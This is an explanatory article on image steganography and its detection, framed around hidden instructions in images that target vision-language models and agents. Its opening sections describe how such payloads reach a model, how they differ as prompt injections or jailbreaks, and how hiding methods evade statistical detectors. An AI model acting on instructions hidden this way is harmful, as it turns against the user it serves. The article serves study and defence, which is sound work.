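# Hidden messages in images and their detection: the contest between steganography and defences for vision-language models

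## How an image can carry a hidden message to an AI model

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file so that its presence goes unnoticed. The file can be a text, a sound recording or a video, but digital images work especially well because a photograph consists of millions of numbers, and small changes to many of them leave the picture looking the same. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether a file contains a hidden message. For most of the history of both practices, one person hid a message, another extracted it, and a third tried to detect it.

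Hidden messages in images can now be aimed at vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models. People give these models invoices, photographs and web pages, and some systems built on them also click, type and run programs on a user's behalf. An attacker can make such a system act against its user by hiding an instruction in an image, in a form that the user overlooks and the model acts on. Whether a defender can detect the image depends a good deal on how the hidden content gets from the file to the model.

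### The prisoners and the warden

The standard model of steganography is the "prisoners' problem", which the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he notices a secret message. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. Simmons had nuclear arms control in mind. As Anderson and Petitcolas recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998), the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side therefore had to study how the other's equipment might smuggle forbidden data past its monitors.

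Suppose that Alice sends a holiday photograph instead of a letter. The untouched photograph is the cover image, the escape plan is the payload, and the photograph with the plan inside it is the stego image. Alice and Bob also share a key, a secret that determines, for example, which pixels hold the message. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) puts this compactly, with c for the cover, k for the key, m for the message and s for the stego object:

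s = Emb(c, k, m)  and  m = Ext(s)

Emb is the embedding function and Ext is the extraction function. If the scheme uses a shared key, Bob also needs it to extract the message. Formal treatments, such as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), add a third algorithm that generates the key. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883.

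A passive warden only inspects the letters, while an active warden also alters them before passing them on. Wartime postal censors were active wardens. Anderson and Petitcolas report that one censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" They also report that censors deleted lovers' X's and shifted the hands of watches in shipments.

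The passive warden's task has an exact definition. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, describe it as a game. The warden first draws as many ordinary messages as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which either hides texts of his own choosing or produces ordinary messages of the same length, and he has to answer 1 or 0. His advantage is

| Pr(he answers 1, given hidden texts) − Pr(he answers 1, given ordinary messages) |

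A warden's advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for never making an error. The hiding method is secure if no warden with realistic computing time can get noticeably above 0. An active warden doesn't need to detect hidden messages, since he may alter every letter whether or not he suspects it.

On today's internet the warden is usually a platform or a filter in front of an AI model, and it knows less than the theory allows. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hiding methods and detectors, assumes a defender who sees the uploaded images but does not know the attacker's algorithm, key or training data. The attacker may not know which detector the platform runs. How well a detector or an attack appears to work depends heavily on which of these assumptions a study makes.

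### From the image file to the model's answer

An image reaches a VLM in steps, and hidden content can get lost at each of them. Software first decodes the file, such as a PNG or JPEG, into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Anything else in the file, such as metadata that records the camera model or a caption, normally goes no further. OpenAI states in its developer guide to image input that its models do not process original file names or metadata, and Anthropic states the same about metadata in *Vision*, its guide for Claude. A sentence typed into a metadata field therefore never reaches these models through the image itself.

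The service then shrinks images that exceed the model's limits, which vary widely. By default, GPT-6 Astra accepts images at their original dimensions up to 65,535 pixels a side, but OpenAI rejects any image that would need more than 30,000 patches. The "low" setting fits every image into 512 × 512 pixels. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept a long edge of up to 2,576 pixels and older ones up to 1,568, though a cap on the total number of patches often forces a smaller size. Google lets developers choose how finely its Gemini models process an image. Google's *Media resolution* recommends a setting with up to 1,120 tokens, the units of input to a language model, for most image analysis.

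The model then divides the image into patches, small squares that it handles as units. Many OpenAI models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Claude's patches are 28 × 28 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service first pads the bottom and right edges of every image up to a multiple of 28, so the same image becomes 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches.

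The vision encoder, a neural network, turns these patches into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. *Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) describes how, in models such as the openly available LLaVA, a further layer converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the vectors from the picture together with those from the user's question and writes its answer. This is dangerous because the model may take an instruction from the stranger's picture as well as from the user's request.

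In many systems, the model can call tools, which are programs that search the web, open files or run code. Their results come back to the model as further input. Anthropic offers tools for operating a computer or a browser that return screenshots to Claude, so a web page that an attacker controls can supply the next image. Gemini has a built-in tool that runs Python code in an isolated environment, according to *Gemini Multimodal Input & Code Execution*, documentation from APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models. If such a program gets the original file, it works on every pixel at full size and can also read the metadata, without the losses that occur on the way to the encoder.

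### Model-readable and tool-decoded payloads

Hidden content can act on a VLM in two ways. A model-readable payload is content that the vision encoder takes in directly, without a separate decoding program. The plainest case is writing so faint that a person overlooks it, but strong enough for the encoder to pick up. A tool-decoded payload does nothing until a separate program extracts it. Sun and colleagues describe malware that collects meme images from social media and extracts commands from them. Such a meme is harmless to a person who only looks at it or a VLM that only describes it.

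A tool-decoded payload can survive only if the exact numbers in the file are preserved or the attacker has added enough redundancy to repair the damage, and someone or something must run the right program with the right key. The program then outputs the message as ordinary text, which a filter can check before it reaches the model. A model-readable payload is never decoded into text this way, so the defender can examine only the pixels and the model's behaviour. However, the attacker can't use a secret key, because the encoder applies the same computation to every image, and the payload must be strong enough to survive resizing and still affect the encoder.

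Pathade's paper is hard to place on either side of this distinction. It uses classical hiding methods, which normally need an extraction program, but hypothesises that vision encoders can "inadvertently extract" the hidden text during normal processing. If that were generally true, many older steganographic methods would work directly on VLMs. Some arithmetic on the simplest method shows how much the hypothesis requires of the encoder.

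### A worked example: the least significant bit

A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits. Changing the last digit, called the least significant bit (LSB), shifts the value by only 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The value 200 is 11001000 in binary and 201 is 11001001. To hide a 1 in a value of 200, a program changes it to 201, and to hide a 0 it leaves the value alone. A colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values, so at one bit per value it can hold 393,216 bytes of hidden data, about as many characters as an average-length novel.

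How much does this damage the picture? If the payload looks like random bits, as any encrypted message does, half of the values already end in the right digit. The other half change by exactly one level. The mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, is therefore ½ × 0² + ½ × 1² = 0.5. Image researchers convert this into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the error with the largest possible value on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), so that a higher figure means a smaller change:

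PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 0.5) ≈ 51 dB

Nobody sees a change of that size. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Pathade reports a PSNR above 38 dB and an SSIM above 0.94. A PSNR of 38 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of about 10, about twenty times that of full LSB hiding, so his images may be altered far more than full LSB hiding would alter them.

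Both measures concern resemblance to the cover image and have little to do with secrecy. Anderson and Petitcolas called simple LSB hiding "trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove", and statistical tests on pixel values expose it even when the changes are invisible. Using a key to scatter the bits over pseudo-randomly chosen pixels makes the warden's work harder, but it does not help against an active warden, since almost any light filtering changes many of the lowest bits.

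Shrinking an image filters out a message hidden in single bits of its pixel values. If a vision encoder accepts only 336 × 336 pixels, a 1024 × 1024 image must shrink by a factor of about 3.05 along each side, so each new pixel stands for about nine old ones (3.05² ≈ 9.3). With plain averaging, the hidden changes of +1, −1 and 0 mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of √(0.5 / 9) ≈ 0.24 levels. After rounding to whole levels, roughly four out of five values match those from a shrunken copy of the untouched cover. The rest differ by one level, and no decoder can work out from that difference which nine bits went in. Real resizing programs weight the pixels in more complicated ways, but they also destroy the individual bits.

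This protection is an accident of low resolution, and it is wearing thin. GPT-6 Astra in its default setting does not shrink a 1024 × 1024 picture at all, and neither does Claude. Even its low setting averages only about four pixels into one. For a large screenshot of 3840 × 2160, Anthropic gives a reduced size of 1456 × 819 on the older Claude models, about seven pixels into one, and 2576 × 1449 on the newer ones, a little over two into one. Developers have good reason to want this. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends original detail for dense scans and tiny labels because it preserves small visual signals that otherwise often get lost. It will preserve an attacker's small signals just as well. (Attackers can also exploit the resizing step itself, with payloads that depend on the size at which the model processes the picture, as in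 *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026).)

Hidden bits that reach the encoder must still affect its output. One of Claude's patches contains 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 colour values, and full LSB hiding changes half of them by one level out of 255. To read the message, the encoder would have to be sensitive to that pattern, keep the bits in order and pass them on as words, but ordinary training on pictures and text gives it little reason to learn this. If the payload is encrypted, the encoder would also need the key. LSB hiding is therefore best thought of as a tool-decoded method, harmless to a model that only views the image but fully readable by one that can run a short program on the original file.

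### Terms that are easy to confuse

Cryptography makes a message unreadable, while steganography hides the fact that a message exists. Alice should use both, encrypting her plan before she hides it.

Watermarking uses many of the same techniques as steganography for a different purpose. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish the two by what counts as a successful attack. The warden beats Alice as soon as he detects that her photograph contains something hidden, while a pirate has to remove a watermark or make it useless as evidence. A good watermark can therefore be easy to detect, and a publisher who hides a copyright mark in a film may be content for everyone to know it exists.

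An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image that steers a model's output, for example by making a classifier mistake one object for another. It need not contain a message that a recipient could extract. The boundary between perturbations and model-readable payloads is blurred, because an attacker can compute a perturbation that makes a VLM behave as though it had received a particular sentence. VLMs can also read signs and documents, so a visible instruction on a poster may influence them. Such text comes close to steganography only when its size, contrast or placement makes people miss it.

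In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that a model processes for its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to make the model produce what its rules forbid. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) describes the indirect form of injection, in which the hostile content arrives through documents, tool outputs or other data instead of the user's message. It also notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models.

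The same stego image can be used for a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but the defender's position differs because only a jailbreaking user helps the model extract the message. That user can supply the key, upload a decoding program or tell the model how to extract the text. Sun and colleagues cite work in which attackers encoded forbidden questions in innocuous images, with error correction so that the model could recover them reliably. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, so the attacker needs either a payload that the encoder can take in without help or a system that runs the extraction on its own.

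### Measuring detectors and attacks

PSNR and SSIM describe how well an image hides its payload from the eye. Detectors need other figures:

- Recall is the share of stego images that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain a payload.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common stego images are, so even a good detector can have low precision when they are rare. If a platform received a million images, 100 of them with hidden payloads, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99 of the 100. It would also flag 9,999 clean images, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Laboratory tests often contain as many stego images as clean ones, and there the same detector would have a precision of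 99%.

Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Pathade reports an overall rate of 24.3%, with a margin of 3.2 points either way, across models including GPT-4V, Claude and LLaVA, and up to 31.8% for hiding methods that use neural networks. He counts an attack as successful if the model's behaviour changes in line with the hidden prompt. A victim would care about that change, but it does not by itself prove that the encoder extracted the hidden words, since disturbing the image can also alter an answer. Sun and colleagues instead require that the payload be recoverable and keep its meaning, so that a model could still carry out a hidden instruction. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so success rates from different papers are comparable only where the goals match.

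## Pixel-level hiding and the first statistical detectors, 1983 to 2009

Böhme, in *Principles of Modern Steganography and Steganalysis*, dates the first work on digital steganography to 1983, when Simmons published the prisoners' problem. In the 1990s programmers wrote hiding tools such as S-Tools, Steganos and Hide4PGP, most of which used LSB replacement, the overwriting of lowest bits. Statistical counts can reveal this change because a photograph's lowest bits are related to its higher ones in ways the eye misses. The method had seemed safe because the change is invisible and the lowest bits look like random camera noise, much as the bits of an encrypted message look random.

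### Pairs of values and the chi-square test

LSB replacement can change a pixel value of 100 to 101, or 101 to 100, but it never changes either to 99 or 102. The 256 possible values therefore fall into 128 closed pairs. Suppose that a picture has 900 pixels at value 100 and 500 at 101, and that Alice hides one encrypted bit in every pixel. About half of each group changes, so roughly 450 pixels move up and 250 move down, leaving about 700 at each value. The same levelling happens in every pair, whereas in an ordinary photograph the two counts usually differ.

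Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, a paper from a 1999 workshop, turned this levelling into a test. The warden does not have the original photograph, but he doesn't need it. Hiding leaves the total of each pair at 1,400, so he can work out from the suspicious image itself that full hiding would put about 700 pixels at each value. He then measures how far the image is from that state:

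χ² = Σ (nᵢ − mᵢ)² / mᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of pixels at the even value of pair i, and mᵢ is the average of the pair's two counts. In the untouched picture, the pair 100/101 adds (900 − 700)² / 700 ≈ 57 to the total. If hiding a message leaves 715 pixels at 100 and 685 at 101, the pair adds only 15² / 700 ≈ 0.3. A low total suggests a hidden message, because the two counts in a pair are rarely that close in untouched photographs.

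The test works best when the message fills consecutive pixels from the start of the image. Westfeld and Pfitzmann applied it to a growing sample that always starts at the first pixel, and the match stays close until the sample extends past the end of the message. A message scattered over a tenth of the pixels is much harder to detect, because it changes the counts in the example only from 900 and 500 to 880 and 520, which could easily be the natural counts of another photograph.

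Westfeld and others made the test more sensitive. Provos (2001), in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, slid a fixed-size sample across the image, so that a distortion in one region could show up even if the rest looked normal. Westfeld, in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, grouped the values differently before counting and could detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in true-colour images, a fifteenth of the three bits that full LSB replacement puts into each pixel.

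### Estimating the length of a message

A better way to catch scattered messages is to compare neighbouring pixels, which a count of values ignores. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, did this with a method called regular-singular (RS) analysis. They divide the picture into small groups of adjacent pixels and measure the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours:

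f(x₁, …, xₙ) = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|

The method then changes some pixels in each group by one level and measures the group's roughness again. A group is regular if it became rougher, singular if it became smoother, and unusable if its roughness stayed the same. Most photographs are fairly smooth on a small scale, so changing pixels usually adds roughness, and regular groups outnumber singular ones.

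Fridrich and colleagues change the pixel values in two ways. Ordinary flipping swaps values within the pairs that LSB replacement uses, such as 100 and 101. Shifted flipping swaps values across those pairs, such as 99 with 100 and 101 with 102. Neither pairing is special in an untouched photograph, so both kinds of flipping give roughly the same shares of regular and singular groups.

LSB replacement destroys this balance. If three neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky each have a value of 100 or 101, and Alice fills their lowest bits with an encrypted message, all eight combinations of values become equally likely. Ordinary flipping swaps the middle pixel between 100 and 101, which makes the group rougher in two cases, smoother in two and no different in four. Shifted flipping moves the middle pixel to 99 or 102, outside the range of its neighbours, which makes the group rougher in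 all eight cases. As the message gets longer, the surplus of regular over singular groups therefore shrinks towards zero under ordinary flipping and grows under shifted flipping.

The warden can use the gap between the two surpluses to estimate how long the message is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspicious image has a surplus of 16% under ordinary flipping and 22% under shifted flipping. The warden inverts every lowest bit in the image, measures again and gets −16% and 38%. He draws a straight line through each pair of measurements, with x = 0 for the image as he received it and x = 1 for the inverted copy:

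16 − 32x = 22 + 16x, so x = −6/48 = −0.125

The lines cross where the two surpluses were equal, which is the state of the untouched cover. Fridrich and colleagues convert x into the share p of pixels that carry the message:

p = x / (x − ½) = −0.125 / −0.625 = 0.2

The message occupies about 20% of the pixels. (Their full formula fits a parabola to the surplus under ordinary flipping, because the real curve bends.)

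In one test of RS analysis, three different programs were each used to hide a message filling 5% of the capacity of a colour photograph. The programs changed between 2.4% and 2.5% of the values in each colour channel, and RS analysis gave estimates of 2.4% to 2.9%. It was less reliable on noisy images, and on a small scanned photograph with no hidden message it estimated that about 2.5% of the values in each channel had changed. Across 331 clean grayscale JPEG images, the estimated message length had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. If those estimates are normally distributed around zero, a warden who flagged everything above 1% would wrongly flag about 2.3% of such images, or 23,000 of every million a platform receives.

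From these results Fridrich and colleagues put the limit for undetected LSB replacement at about 0.005 bits per pixel in high-quality images. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels could then carry 5,243 bits, or 655 bytes, instead of the 393,216 bytes that fit when the message uses every lowest bit. That is enough for a paragraph of text, which may be all an attacker needs to hide an instruction that a program extracts for an AI model. The group had already warned of a similar danger in 2001, when they wrote that a small Trojan horse could activate malicious code hidden in images, and they wanted every virus scanner to look for it.

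Both the chi-square test and RS analysis depend on the closed pairs, so a small change to the hiding method defeats them. In LSB matching, when a pixel's lowest bit is wrong, the program adds or subtracts one at random. A value of 100 can become 99 or 101, and the pairs no longer level out. Ker's *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* describes this as much harder to detect than LSB replacement. Like other random noise, LSB matching smooths an image's histogram, the chart of how many pixels have each value, and a mathematical transform of the histogram makes the smoothing measurable. An existing detector based on this effect failed on grayscale images because the warden did not know how smooth the original histogram was. Ker estimated that from a shrunken copy of the image, in which the hidden changes largely average out. He also counted the values of neighbouring pixels in pairs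 instead of singly. His detectors were far more reliable than the earlier ones.

### The move to JPEG: OutGuess and F5

Alice also had a practical problem, because people mostly exchange photographs as JPEG files, and saving a picture as a JPEG scrambles the lowest bits of its pixels. Fridrich and colleagues had already shown that JPEG compression leaves a fingerprint in the pixels that even very small changes disturb, so she could not solve this by hiding her message in the pixels of an old JPEG and saving the result in another format.

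The alternative is to hide the message in the JPEG data. A JPEG encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe how strongly different wave patterns appear in it. It rounds the coefficients coarsely, then stores them without further loss. Jsteg, released in 1993, was probably the first tool to hide data in JPEGs, according to Böhme and Westfeld (2004). It replaced the lowest bits of the rounded coefficients with message bits. The coefficients formed the same kind of pairs as pixel values, so the chi-square test detected the hidden messages reliably.

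Provos wrote a tool called OutGuess to get around that test. It scattered the message across the image with a keyed random number generator, which defeated the original version of the test but not his own sliding version, so he added a correction step. If 900 coefficients have one value of a pair, 500 have the other, and the message uses 40% of them, hiding changes 180 of the 900 and 100 of the 500, so the counts become 820 and 580. OutGuess then changes 80 coefficients that carry no message from the second value back to the first, which restores the counts to 900 and 500. No test that relies only on how often each value occurs can then tell the image from its cover. The correction works only while enough unused coefficients remain, and Provos limited messages to half of the usable positions.

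He tested this on 54 photographs he had taken around Ann Arbor, Michigan, hiding the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark* in each. The compressed chapter was about 14,700 bits long, and the images averaged 46,000 usable coefficients. The sliding chi-square test detected the uncorrected images but not the corrected ones. It also detected images with a cruder correction, which balanced zeros against ones and left the histogram more distorted than before.

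In 2002 Fridrich's group broke OutGuess by measuring jumps in brightness along the edges of JPEG blocks, which a histogram doesn't record. These faint jumps appear because JPEG compresses each block separately. Changing coefficients makes them larger, and OutGuess's histogram corrections add more changes. The warden can hide a second message of maximum length in the suspicious image and see how much the jumps grow. They grow less if the image already contains a message, because some of the new changes undo old ones, and the warden can estimate that message's length from how much less they grow.

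Westfeld published F5 in 2001. When a coefficient has the wrong bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero instead of swapping values within pairs, so a 3 becomes a 2 and a −2 becomes a −1. The histogram keeps the natural shape of a slightly more compressed picture, and the chi-square test does not detect the message. F5 also makes fewer changes for the same message. It can store two bits in three coefficients if Bob reads one bit from the combined parity of coefficients 1 and 3 and the other from that of coefficients 2 and 3. Alice then changes at most one coefficient, and none in a quarter of cases, so two bits need 0.75 changes on average, compared with 1 for plain replacement.

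F5 moves coefficients one step towards zero, which turns some coefficients of 1 and −1 into zeros. Bob skips zeros when he reads the message, so Alice has to hide those bits again, and the zeros pile up. *Steganalysis of JPEG Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea, 2003) broke F5 by estimating how many zeros the cover had. The warden decodes the image, cuts off a few rows and columns of pixels and compresses it again with the same settings. The new blocks no longer line up with the old ones, so most traces of hiding disappear, but the picture and its typical coefficients barely change. If the cropped copy has 4,000 coefficients of size 1 and 2,000 of size 2, and F5 has reduced a tenth of each, the suspicious file will have about 400 extra zeros and 4,000 − 400 + 200 = 3,800 coefficients of size 1. The warden can use these differences to estimate the fraction of coefficients that F5 reduced.

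A later method, MB2, used a statistical model to keep the coefficient histograms plausible and made extra changes to reduce the jumps at block edges. Westfeld (2009), in *Better Steganalysis (BEST)*, attacked it with measurements aimed at those changes. Another method changed only pixels whose neighbourhoods met certain criteria, to preserve the statistics of adjacent values. A warden could apply the same criteria and compare the usable pixels with the unusable ones. This detected the method even more reliably than the chi-square test detected simple LSB replacement with a similar amount of data.

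New hiding methods repeatedly preserved the statistic that had exposed the previous method, but were detected through another. The warden had an advantage because he needed to find only one statistic that Alice had failed to preserve. But he had to study each method before he could attack it, and detectors trained on many statistics at once matured only later.

### Cachin's definition of security

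Is there a kind of security that doesn't depend on which test the warden thinks of next? Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined one. He treats every possible image as having some probability P_C of being sent when Alice is innocent and some probability P_S when she is hiding a message. Security depends on how far apart these distributions are, which he measures by the relative entropy, or divergence:

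D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over all images x. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the system is perfectly secure, because the images give the warden no information about whether they hide a message. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if D is at most ε.

D limits every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented. Let A be the set of images that a detector flags. Its false-positive rate α is P_C(A), the probability that an innocent image falls into A. Its miss rate β is 1 − P_S(A). Adding them gives

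α + β = 1 − ( P_S(A) − P_C(A) )

The difference in brackets is the warden's advantage, as Hopper and colleagues define it. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that the probabilities which two distributions assign to the same set can differ by at most √(D/2), with D in natural logarithms. It follows that

α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

For D = 0.02 the square root is 0.1, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean images must miss at least 85% of the stego images. Cachin also shows that a warden who may never accuse an innocent person (α = 0) has a miss rate of at least e^(−D), which is about 98% here.

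This protection weakens as Alice sends more images. If she sends n independent images, each with a divergence of 0.02, the total divergence is 0.02n. The bound falls to 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29 after 50 images and to zero after 100, when it no longer guarantees any protection. Cachin shows that for long series, the best detector's miss rate falls exponentially with n.

Nobody can write down P_C for real photographs, and Cachin warned that his model is only as good as its description of real data. If covers were uniformly random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure under his definition, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Alice can therefore prove her security only relative to a model of photographs, and OutGuess had in effect used a model consisting of a single histogram.

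### The square root law

In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Andrew Ker and colleagues found that if Alice's imitation of ordinary photographs is close but imperfect, the payload she can send at a fixed risk of detection can grow only with the square root of the number of pixels. An image with four times the pixels can therefore carry only twice the payload.

The reason lies in how D grows. With no payload D is zero, its lowest possible value, and near its lowest point a smooth curve is roughly a parabola. If Alice hides m bits evenly among n pixels, each pixel therefore adds an amount proportional to (m/n)². Summed over all n pixels, this gives

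D ≈ c · n · (m/n)² = c · m²/n

where c depends on the hiding method and the kind of image. To keep D constant, m must grow in proportion to √n. Suppose that a million pixels can carry 5,000 bits at D = 0.02. Four million pixels can then carry 10,000 bits at the same risk. If Alice put in 20,000 bits, keeping the same rate per pixel, D would rise to 0.08 and the guaranteed sum of the warden's errors would drop from 0.9 to 0.8. With a hundred million pixels at that rate, the guarantee would be gone. Larger images give the warden more evidence, and the evidence accumulates faster than the random variation that conceals it.

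The simplest version of the square root law assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true of photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the law to chains in which each pixel depends on the one before it, which is still a very simple model of an image. The derivation also assumes that Alice spreads her changes evenly, that her method stays the same as the image grows and that each message bit requires a fixed number of changes. Codes like the one in F5 relax the last assumption somewhat.

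The most important assumption is that Alice does not know the cover distribution exactly. If she did, she could make D zero for any payload up to a fixed rate, and her capacity would grow in proportion to the number of pixels. The Markov paper argues that neither side perfectly knows the source of real digital media, so perfectly secure systems for such covers are unlikely ever to exist. This argument does not apply to covers that a computer generates from a known distribution.

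Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguishes the law as a theorem, which holds only under the conditions of its proof, from the law as a rule of thumb, which has been a robust guide well beyond them. The 2008 paper's experiments with three real hiding methods were an early test of the rule outside the simplest models. The rule applies to Alice's whole correspondence as well as to a single picture, because the divergences of separate images add up. A warden who can link many images to one sender therefore has a better chance of detection than one who must judge each image alone. If an attacker sends a short instruction in one large image to each of many strangers, the warden has little evidence to combine.

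## Adaptive hiding against trained detectors, 2010 to 2021

The square root law assumes that Alice spreads her changes evenly over the picture. From 2010 on, the best hiding methods put nearly all their changes into grass, hair, gravel and camera noise, where a warden cannot easily predict a pixel's original value. Wardens responded by training detectors, at first on thousands of hand-designed statistics and later using neural networks that learned their own.

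### Putting a price on every change

Content-adaptive embedding gives each pixel i a cost ρᵢ, which is high where a change would be easy to detect, as in clear sky, and low in texture. Alice then looks for the stego image that carries her message at the lowest total cost:

minimise D(c, s) = Σ ρᵢ · [sᵢ ≠ cᵢ]  subject to  Ext(s) = m

The bracket equals 1 if pixel i has changed and 0 otherwise. This sum treats each change as equally detectable whether or not neighbouring pixels also change, a simplification that *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) points out.

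Bob does not know which pixels Alice judged safest to change, so she needs a code that lets him read the message without that information. F5's method of hiding two bits in the parities of three coefficients can be adapted to do this. If both bits are wrong, Alice can change coefficient 3, which counts towards both, or change 1 and 2 together. Suppose coefficient 3 lies in the sky, where a change adds 10 to the total distortion, while the other two lie in grass, where each change adds 1. Alice changes 1 and 2 for a total distortion of 2, and Bob reads the message from the same parities either way. Syndrome-trellis codes do this for a whole image with long chains of overlapping parities. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, these codes give nearly optimal results and have a structure that a computer can search efficiently.

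Theory gives the best that any such code could do. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, use the standard result. If a pixel may go up or down by one at equal cost, the probability of each change is

πᵢ = e^(−λρᵢ) / (1 + 2e^(−λρᵢ))

where λ is a number that Alice adjusts until the message just fits. The exponential makes the outcome very lopsided. Take a picture of a million pixels, half grass at cost 1 and half sky at cost 5, and a message of 400,000 bits. The formula gives λ ≈ 2.34, and Alice changes about 81,000 grass pixels and 8 sky pixels. Had she ignored the costs, about 62,500 changes would have been enough, but half of them would have landed in the sky. Adaptive hiding therefore changes more pixels than even spreading does and is still harder to detect.

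### How HUGO, WOW and UNIWARD set the costs

Adaptive hiding depends on the cost assigned to each change, and nobody knows the true costs. HUGO, presented in 2010 by Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas, based its costs on the detectors of the day, which counted patterns of differences between neighbouring pixels. It uses a much larger version of the same model, with more than ten million entries, and sets the cost of each change by how much it disturbs the counts. Changes that disturb the patterns of smooth areas have the highest costs. HUGO's designers reported that it could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of detectability.

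Edges are a problem for this kind of scheme. The line of a roof against the sky looks busy if one crosses it, but a warden who follows the line can predict the next pixel very well. WOW, which Vojtěch Holub and Jessica Fridrich published in 2012, runs horizontal, vertical and diagonal filters over the image and gives a pixel a low cost only if it is hard to predict in all three directions. The cost is a sum of reciprocals:

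ρ = 1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂ + 1/ξ₃

Each ξ measures how unpredictable a pixel's surroundings are in one direction. A pixel in gravel with values of 10, 10 and 10 has an embedding cost of 0.3. A pixel on the roof line with values of 10, 10 and 0.1 has an embedding cost of 10.2, because the one predictable direction contributes 10 to the sum.

UNIWARD (2014) uses similar filters but measures relative change. If W stands for the filtered image, the distortion is

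D(c, s) = Σ |W(c) − W(s)| / (σ + |W(c)|)

summed over all positions and directions, with a small constant σ that prevents division by zero. With σ = 1, a change of 0.4 adds 0.27 to the total where the filter output was 0.5, as in sky, and only 0.008 where it was 50, as in grass. The formula works for JPEG files too, since Alice can decompress the picture and measure there what a change to a coefficient does. Researchers call that version J-UNIWARD, and most of the experiments below use it.

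### Rich models and neural networks

A warden can no longer expect a single statistic to reveal adaptive hiding, so Fridrich and Jan Kodovský's rich models (2012) combine many weak ones. The warden first predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error, called the residual. This removes most of the picture and leaves noise in which a change of one level is easier to detect. He rounds each residual to one of five values, from −2 to 2, and counts how often each of the 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of four adjacent residuals occurs. Repeating this with dozens of different predictors gives 34,671 statistics in the full model. He then trains an ensemble of many simple classifiers, each on a random selection of these statistics, and they vote on whether the image hides a message.

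Detectors gradually moved from hand-designed predictors to ones learned by neural networks. Xu-Net (2016) still began with one fixed filter that computes residuals, and Yedroudj-Net (2018) began with thirty filters from the rich model. SRNet, which Fridrich's group published soon after, learns all its filters from examples. It also avoids averaging neighbouring values in its first layers, because averaging would wash out changes of plus and minus one, as shrinking an image does.

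Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, compared an older generation of detectors, built on the handmade JPEG feature sets DCTR (8,000 statistics) and GFR (17,000), with a 20-layer network that Guanshuo Xu designed after Xu-Net. They hid messages with J-UNIWARD in greyscale crops of 256 × 256 pixels, trained each detector on 150,000 of them and tested it on 100,000 others. The detection error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so 50% is as bad as guessing. The payload is measured in bits per non-zero AC coefficient, which is any non-zero JPEG coefficient other than the one in each block that stores average brightness.

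| Payload | DCTR error | GFR error | Xu's network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 44.8% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| 0.3 | 40.8% | 36.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.4 | 36.3% | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

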